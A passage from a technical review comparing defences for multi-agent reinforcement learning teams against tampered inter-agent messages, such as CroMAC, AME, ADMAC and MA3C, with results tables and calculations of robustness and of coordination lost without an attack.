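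| Foraging, AME | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.36 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| Traffic Junction, CroMAC | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.31 ± 0.23 | 0.29 ± 0.12 | 0.31 ± 0.09 | 0.37 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.16 | 0.32 ± 0.18 |
| Traffic Junction, AME | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.06 |
| StarCraft, CroMAC | 0.64 ± 0.12 | 0.53 ± 0.07 | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.18 | 0.59 ± 0.08 | 0.41 ± 0.14 | 0.34 ± 0.03 |
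| StarCraft, AME | 0.52 ± 0.24 | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.44 ± 0.13 | 0.45 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |

CroMAC leads in 24 of the 28 comparisons, AME leads in three, and they tie in one. The table's caption does not define the spreads, but they are probably standard deviations over the five training runs. AME's last Hallway entry has a mean success rate of 0.10 and a spread of 0.20, and five success rates with that mean cannot have a standard error above 0.10. If the spread is a standard deviation, one team succeeded about half the time and the other four almost never did.

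On this reading, CroMAC's lead of 0.49 in Hallway under PGD is more than four times its standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance. AME's lead of 0.09 in StarCraft at the largest budget is about two and a half times its standard error, which is weaker evidence, particularly for one result picked out of 28.

In Traffic Junction, neither method did clearly worse under attack than without one, so CroMAC's lead has little to do with robustness. In StarCraft, AME won 38% of its games without an attack and at least that many under every attack, while CroMAC's win rate fell from 65% to 34%. AME may have stayed stable because its units had learned to rely very little on messages, so attacking the messages could not do much harm. AME's lead at the largest budget therefore isn't a good measure of how well it protects communication.

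The Hallway results include a third method, labelled REC, which the caption does not explain. It scored 0.90 under PGD, nearly as well as CroMAC. The foraging budgets appear in the order 0.02, 0.25, 0.03, 0.35 and 0.4, so three of them are probably ten times too large. The PGD attack is fairly weak because it takes only three steps, each a third of the budget. A longer search, or an attack aimed at AME's vote, might do more damage.

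### Why the two results are compatible

Yuan and colleagues let the attacker alter every message, so AME had no clean subset to rely on. In the junction example, suppose eight cars all send (0.4, 0.6) to warn of an approaching car, and the receiver averages whichever two messages it is using. If an attacker changes every message to (0.5, 0.5), all 28 pairs give the wrong answer and the receiving car goes. The unanimous vote easily passes AME's check for two false messages, but that check is valid only if the other six are unchanged.

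The teams are also too small for AME to give a useful certificate. Hallway and the foraging task in the table each have three agents, so each agent receives two messages. AME requires the number of false messages, C, to be less than (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so it can't certify a decision against even one. With one message per subset (k = 1), there are only two subsets, and the vote is tied if they lead to different actions. With k = 2, a single subset contains both messages, so there is no ensemble.

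Another difficulty is that some messages contain information that no other message does. In Hallway, an agent can learn its teammates' positions only from their messages, so an agent that has to wait for two others needs to hear from both. AME still succeeded in 98% of unattacked episodes, so its agents evidently found a strategy that works with partial information. But if an attacker alters the only report of an agent's position, no other message can correct it. Yuan and colleagues modified the foraging task so that only one agent can see the map, which makes that agent's messages just as hard to check.

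The StarCraft team has 11 units, enough for AME to certify against up to four false messages out of ten. However, most of the information the team needs comes from one Overseer near the enemy. With k = 1, each subset holds one message, so the Overseer's message is in only one of the ten subsets. This gives AME's units an incentive to learn to act without messages, which is consistent with their steady win rate.

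Yuan and colleagues also did not test the attack AME was designed to stop, in which an attacker replaces a few messages entirely. CroMAC would have no guarantee against this attack. Its messages can be outputs of a recurrent network, with values between −1 and 1, so replacing a message could change each value by up to 2. That is four times CroMAC's training budget in Hallway and about 270 times its budget in the StarCraft task. CroMAC's fusion step could make the attack more damaging because it lets an attacker increase a false message's weight.

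### A trained defence against replaced messages

Training can also target arbitrary corruption directly. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) presents ADMAC, in which an agent judges each message separately. For example, an agent that has already searched a location and found nothing has reason to distrust a message that places the target there.

An ADMAC agent first gives every action a preference score based on its own history. Each message then adds a further set of scores, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that a reliability estimator assigns to the message. If $b$ is the agent's own set of scores, $s_j$ the scores from message $j$ and $w_j$ its weight, the total is

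$$v=b+\sum_j w_j s_j,$$

and a softmax turns it into action probabilities. To train the estimator, the researchers replace a third of the messages with random ones and alter another third using gradients. They label a message reliable if it gives an above-average score to the action the agent would most probably take without an attack. An honest message can therefore count as unreliable if it points the agent in the wrong direction.

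One study compared ADMAC with AME, adversarial training and an undefended TarMAC team in three tasks with five agents each. The attacker changed each message with a fixed probability, using Gaussian noise, a random search or one of two gradient methods. ADMAC was more robust than the alternatives. This is a rare direct test of AME and trained defences under the same attack, but the conditions did not always satisfy AME's assumptions. Each agent receives four messages, so AME can certify against only one false message. For example, if the attacker changed each message with a probability of 25%, more than one of the four would be false 26% of the time. In one task, each agent is also the only one that knows where its treasure is, so teammates cannot confirm its messages.

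ADMAC's advantage has no formal proof. If a false message receives a weight near 1, the only limit on its influence is the size of the scores the network can produce. None of the four test attacks used reinforcement learning to find messages to which the estimator gives high weights.

### What each method offers

| Method | Threat model | Guarantee | Network passes per decision | Evidence under attack |
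|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA3C | Bounded changes to every message | None | One | Average success of 62% to 98% against unseen attackers from the same method |
| Smoothness penalty | Bounded changes to every message | None without a separate bound on the network | One | Tests on whole observations, none on messages alone |
| CroMAC | Bounded changes to every message | Bounds around an encoding of the true state, with no proof for the messages | One, after encoding each message | Better than AME in 24 of 28 comparisons |
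| AME | Up to C replaced messages | Some clean subset supports the action, or the action lies within the clean range | 28 for eight messages with k = 2 | Little loss with up to two false messages in FoodCollector and InventoryManager |
| ADMAC | Any change to some of the messages | None | One, after scoring each message | More robust than AME and adversarial training in three tasks |

The last column does not rank the methods, because the tasks, attacks and measures differ between rows.

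An agent could combine the two kinds of certificate. Suppose an attacker replaces two of eight messages and shifts the other six by up to ε, and the network's action values have a Lipschitz constant of at most L for every pair of messages. The agent counts a pair's vote only if the gap between its best and second-best action values exceeds 2Lε. If an action gets more than 13 such votes, at least one comes from a pair without a replaced message, and that pair would have led to the same action before the shift. For continuous actions that change by at most $L_a\varepsilon$ under the shift, the median stays within the clean range widened by $L_a\varepsilon$ on each side. This combination needs a smooth network and overlapping messages, and none of the papers discussed here tests it.

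No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested both families of defence under both threat models. A fair experiment would use at least nine agents and compare a task in which several teammates can report the same fact with one in which only one can. It would include AME with an ordinary network, AME with a network trained on bounded perturbations, and a single receiver trained against a population of attackers that can replace whole messages. If the single receiver matched AME against newly trained attackers, the poor result for adversarial training in 2022 would seem to be due to the short training procedure. If it failed even with more attackers and a larger network, the case for building the vote into the receiver would be stronger.

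## How much coordination is lost when nobody attacks?

Training agents to resist false messages can also make them respond less to true ones. In published tests, the cost ranges from nothing to the entire benefit of communication. It is highest when only one agent knows what the others need, or when messages with different meanings lie close together. (Calculations without a named source are elementary ones made for this reference.)

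### Measuring the loss

Let $R_d$ be the return of a defended team that nobody attacks. As before, $R_1$ is the return of an undefended team under the same conditions, and $R_0$ that of a team trained without messages. The clean loss, and the same loss as a share of what communication adds, are

$$\Delta=R_1-R_d,\qquad \eta=\frac{R_1-R_d}{R_1-R_0}.$$

In the invented example from the discussion of testing, $R_0=70$ and $R_1=100$, so communication adds 30 points. One defended team earns 72 without an attack, a clean loss of 28. This is 28% of the undefended return but 93% of what communication adds, which shows that the team has almost stopped using its messages. The other team earns 90 and loses 10, or 33% of the benefit. An attack lowers its return by another 8 points, so more than half of its total shortfall of 18 is present without an attack.

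When a study omits $R_0$ but scores cannot fall below zero, $\eta$ is at least $\Delta/R_1$. A poorly trained baseline makes $R_0$ too low and the share lost too small. In Hallway, agents know only their own positions and must reach the goal together. A team could in principle succeed without messages if every agent learned to arrive at the same fixed step, but the team without messages that Yuan and colleagues trained for their CroMAC experiments performed worst in every task.

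### Why a smooth receiver may ignore a warning

Suppose one message should make action $a$ better than $b$ by $g$, and another message at distance $d$ should make $b$ better than $a$ by $g$. Between them, the lead of $a$ over $b$ has to change by $2g$. If every action value has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, the lead can change by at most $2Ld$, so the limit must satisfy

$$L\ge\frac{g}{d}.$$

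In the invented junction example, the warning (0.4, 0.6) and the clear-road message (0.6, 0.4) are 0.2 apart. Stopping should lead going by 0.5 after the warning, and going should lead stopping by 0.9 after the clear-road message. The average lead is 0.7, so $L$ must be at least $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$.

Now limit $L$ to 2, so that each action value can differ by at most 0.4 between the two messages. If one message in ten is a warning and training minimizes the squared error, the best values within the limit are:

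| Message | True value of stopping | True value of going | Limited value of stopping | Limited value of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| Clear road | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.22 | 2.06 |

The car now goes whichever message it receives. Most of the error falls on the warning because it is rare. If both messages were equally common, stopping would have a lead of 0.2 after a warning under the same limit, and the car would still make the right choice every time. It may therefore be hard to tell from a team's average return that a smoothness limit has erased a rare but important distinction.

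If a receiver uses its values only to rank actions, it can meet the smoothness limit by scaling all the values down. This also shrinks the gaps between them, so the receiver becomes no more robust. Action probabilities cannot be scaled down this way, because going from never stopping to always stopping over a distance of 0.2 requires a slope of 5. ERNIE's theorem that smooth, nearly optimal policies exist does not help here, since it assumes that similar inputs lead to similar rewards and future states.

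### Rewarding agents for listening

Smoothness penalties make an agent's actions less sensitive to the messages it receives, whereas research on how agents learn to communicate has tried to increase that sensitivity. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, use "positive listening" to mean that the messages an agent receives change how it acts. They found that messages can reflect what a sender is about to do without influencing the receiver. Informative messages therefore don't prove that agents are communicating, and a tester has to change the messages and see whether the receiver's actions change.

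In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) added a training loss that encourages agents to listen. The loss rewards a receiver when its action probabilities with a message differ from those without one. Agents trained with this loss and a similar one that encourages informative messages performed better than agents trained without them.

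A listening loss can be compatible with a smoothness penalty because the two compare different pairs of inputs. The penalty compares a message with altered versions at most ε away, while the listening loss compares it with no message. A receiver can satisfy both if the messages that call for different actions, and the blank input that stands for silence, are all more than 2ε apart. If any two of these are closer, the same altered input could have come from either, and the losses conflict. None of the defences discussed here combines the two losses.

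A listening loss rewards any change in the action probabilities, including harmful ones, so a receiver could score well by reacting strongly to irrelevant details. Researchers still need to measure clean return to see whether listening helps.

### CroMAC and AME without an attack

Yuan and colleagues' main table for CroMAC includes success rates without an attack:

| Task | CroMAC | AME |
|---|---|---|
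| Hallway | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Foraging | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.04 |
| Traffic Junction | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.07 |
| StarCraft | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.12 |

AME does slightly better in the first two tasks, and CroMAC does much better in the other two. The table has no undefended team for comparison, so it doesn't show how much either method lowers the success rate when nobody attacks. But no success rate can exceed 1, which limits the possible loss. In Hallway, CroMAC lost at most 0.07 and AME at most 0.02. In Traffic Junction, the limits are 0.69 for CroMAC and 0.88 for AME, which are too high to be very informative.

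The missing comparison appears only as learning curves for an undefended team with full communication, a team without messages, and CroMAC, all tested without attacks on eight versions of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues report that the undefended team can solve every task and that CroMAC performs comparably. These claims are hard to reconcile with CroMAC's success rate of 0.31 in Traffic Junction. Either the undefended team solved that task and CroMAC did much worse, or both scored around 0.31 and "solve" overstates the undefended team's result.

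In the MA3C experiments, an undefended team won 63% of its games on the same StarCraft map. Compared with that figure, CroMAC's 65% would imply no loss when nobody attacks. But AME won 60% in the MA3C experiments and only 38% in CroMAC's, so differences in set-up can change win rates by more than the loss being measured.

How much coordination CroMAC loses without an attack should also depend on $\kappa$, the constant that sets how far the encoding of the state may vary during robust training. When two encodings require different actions, their overlap loss can be zero only if they differ by more than $2\kappa\varepsilon$ in at least one component, so a larger $\kappa$ makes them harder to keep distinct. Yuan and colleagues warn that too large a $\kappa$ may make the policy too smooth to be optimal. Their experiment with different values of $\kappa$ examines robustness and does not measure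 the coordination lost without an attack.

### Training against a population

MA3C's results do include an undefended team. The table below shows that team's clean success rate minus each defended team's, so a negative number means the defended team did better.

| Task | Undefended success rate | MA3C | Random noise | One attacker | Population, no diversity | AME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
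| Hallway, three corridors | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| StarCraft, Overseer and 2 Roaches | 0.81 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| StarCraft, Overseer and 10 Banelings | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gold Panner, 4 regions | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Gold Panner, 9 regions | 0.82 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

MA3C's average loss is 0.01, and its largest, 0.06, is close to the standard deviation of 0.05 across its training runs. Training against one attacker caused much larger losses in Hallway, which Yuan and colleagues take as evidence that adversarial training may damage communication. The standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.47 suggest, more specifically, that training broke down in some runs, while the teams that learned the task lost little. The population without the diversity rule had the same problem in the three-corridor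 task.

Whether a clean loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. In the two-corridor Hallway, MA3C costs 0.06 without an attack and adds 0.82 under a learned attack, so it pays off if attackers strike in more than about 7% of episodes:

$$\frac{0.06}{0.06+0.82}\approx 0.07.$$

For training against one attacker, the break-even rate is 47%.

AME in Gold Panner is the clearest case of a defence removing the benefit of communication. In the nine-region version, the AME team never succeeded, so it cannot have done better than a team without messages. In the four-region version, it lost at least 74% of the benefit (0.65/0.88). Yuan and colleagues suggest that some channels are vital in this task and that AME's small subsets can leave them out.

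### AME's trade-off

A short calculation shows that this weakness is built into the vote. If a receiver gets $n$ messages and forms every subset of $k$, each message appears in a share $k/n$ of the subsets. To keep clean subsets in the majority when one message may be false, AME needs

$$\frac{k}{n}<\frac12.$$

If only one sender knows a fact, its message can win a majority only if $k/n$ is greater than ½. A vote that always overrules one false message therefore also overrules one uniquely informed sender. With discrete actions, the informed sender can still win if the subsets without its message split their votes among several choices. In Gold Panner, each of the three agents receives two messages, so with $k=1$ the only useful report gets one vote out of two.

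Sun and colleagues varied $k$ and charted the results. AME's clean reward rose as $k$ increased. At $k=N-1$, the receiver uses all its messages and AME becomes the undefended policy. With nine agents in FoodCollector, they judged $k=2$ a good balance between clean reward and robustness to two false messages. The agents' reports overlap in that game, which probably keeps the loss of clean reward small.

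To reduce the loss further, Sun and colleagues suggest training policies for several values of $k$ and switching between them, for example by choosing a larger $k$ when the winning action gets too few votes. But an attacker could scatter the votes to make the agent switch to a less robust policy.

The other is to remove suspicious messages before the vote. With 30 agents and three false messages, removing one of the false messages raises the largest suitable $k$ from 5 to 8. The full vote would then need about 3.1 million network passes per decision, so the agent would have to sample the subsets. If the detector removed an honest message instead, the guarantee for $k=8$ would no longer hold.

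### When a defence improves clean performance

The results for DMAC, which trains teams to cope with closed channels, show no loss of performance when nobody attacks. Ma and colleagues applied three defences to two communication systems. The table gives the loss without an attack, in percentage points of win rate.

| System and defence | StarCraft | Cooperative navigation | Traffic Junction | Predator–prey |
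|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, AME | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| T2MAC, ℜ-MACRL filter | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| T2MAC, DMAC | −2.5 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| I2C, AME | −0.2 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| I2C, ℜ-MACRL filter | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| I2C, DMAC | −2.5 | −3.5 | −5.2 | −5.7 |

The filter loses up to 2.5 points, which Ma and colleagues attribute to it changing correct messages. This loss depends on how often the filter raises a false alarm and is unrelated to smoothness.

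DMAC improved the win rate in all eight comparisons. Spreading communication over more channels may have helped the teams coordinate. But DMAC also retrains a policy that has already learned the task, while the undefended rows show the original policies, so the gain may partly come from the extra training. A control team with the same amount of extra training and no closed channels would separate the effect of training from the effect of closing channels.

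AME's gains need a similar explanation, since a receiver that uses only some of its messages has no more information than one that uses them all. Training on random subsets might prevent overfitting, or the AME teams might have trained for longer. The tables have no error bars, so gains of a few tenths of a point may also be due to chance.

ERNIE's clean loss is also negative, at −15.6 in unchanged traffic. But the traffic-light agents had no learned message code, so the result provides little evidence about the problem of closely spaced messages.

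### Which studies report the comparison?

| Defence | Undefended team without an attack | Team trained without messages |
|---|---|---|
| CroMAC | Learning curves, absent from the main table | Learning curves |
| MA3C | Success rates | Absent from the main comparison |
| DMAC | Win rates | Absent from the main comparison |
| AME | Charts | Charts |
| ERNIE | Average rewards | Not applicable to the traffic-light task |

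CroMAC's main table is therefore the only one that omits the undefended comparison. More papers fail to print a no-communication score, which prevents an exact calculation of $\eta$ for MA3C and DMAC. A loss of 0.06 in Hallway is minor if a team without messages nearly always fails, but it would be most of the benefit of communication if such a team succeeded 90% of the time.

### Reducing the clean loss

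One remedy is to add the robust loss late, as Yuan and colleagues do in CroMAC. The minimum slope suggests why adding it early would do harm. Early in training, the encoder may place the two junction messages only 0.01 apart, and the receiver then needs a slope of 70 to distinguish them, compared with 3.5 once they are 0.2 apart. A strong penalty this early teaches the receiver to ignore both messages, and the encoder then gets no reward for separating them.

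The only direct evidence for starting the robust loss late is Yuan and colleagues' remark that the loss hinders early training. Their sensitivity tests vary $\kappa$, the weight limit and the three loss weights, but not the starting time. DMAC's clean results are consistent with a benefit from starting late, since DMAC also begins with a trained team. Even with a late start, the robust loss made training unstable when Yuan and colleagues combined CroMAC with QPLEX, another algorithm that combines the agents' action values. For the comparison, they used the best result reached during training, which can make a method look better than a developer could expect from a single finished run.

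Another remedy is to raise the attack budget gradually, which gives the encoder time to move its messages apart before the receiver has to treat a wide region around each one as the same message. For small budgets, a smoothness penalty grows with ε², so at half the final budget it has only about a quarter of its final strength. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used such a schedule for image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. This supports the remedy only indirectly, because in learned communication the encoder can change the distance between the receiver's inputs. Yuan and colleagues list one fixed training budget per task for CroMAC and do not compare it with a rising one.

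Local smoothing attacks the problem more directly, because it leaves the receiver free to change quickly between messages. If the action values must stay constant within ε of two messages, the whole change has to happen over the remaining distance, which requires

$$L\ge\frac{g}{d-2\varepsilon}.$$

For the junction messages and a budget of 0.05, this is 0.7/0.1, or 7. That is twice the global minimum of 3.5, but the receiver is this steep only where no permitted message can fall, so the steepness gives an attacker no advantage. At a budget of 0.1, no distance remains, so the encoder has to spread the messages further apart.

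The evidence that local smoothing preserves performance is mixed, and the robot experiments that compared local with global methods involved no messages. CroMAC combines a global limit on its encoder's weights with a local overlap loss, which acts only around the encodings that occur in training. Removing each part in turn and measuring coordination without attacks would show which one reduces it more.
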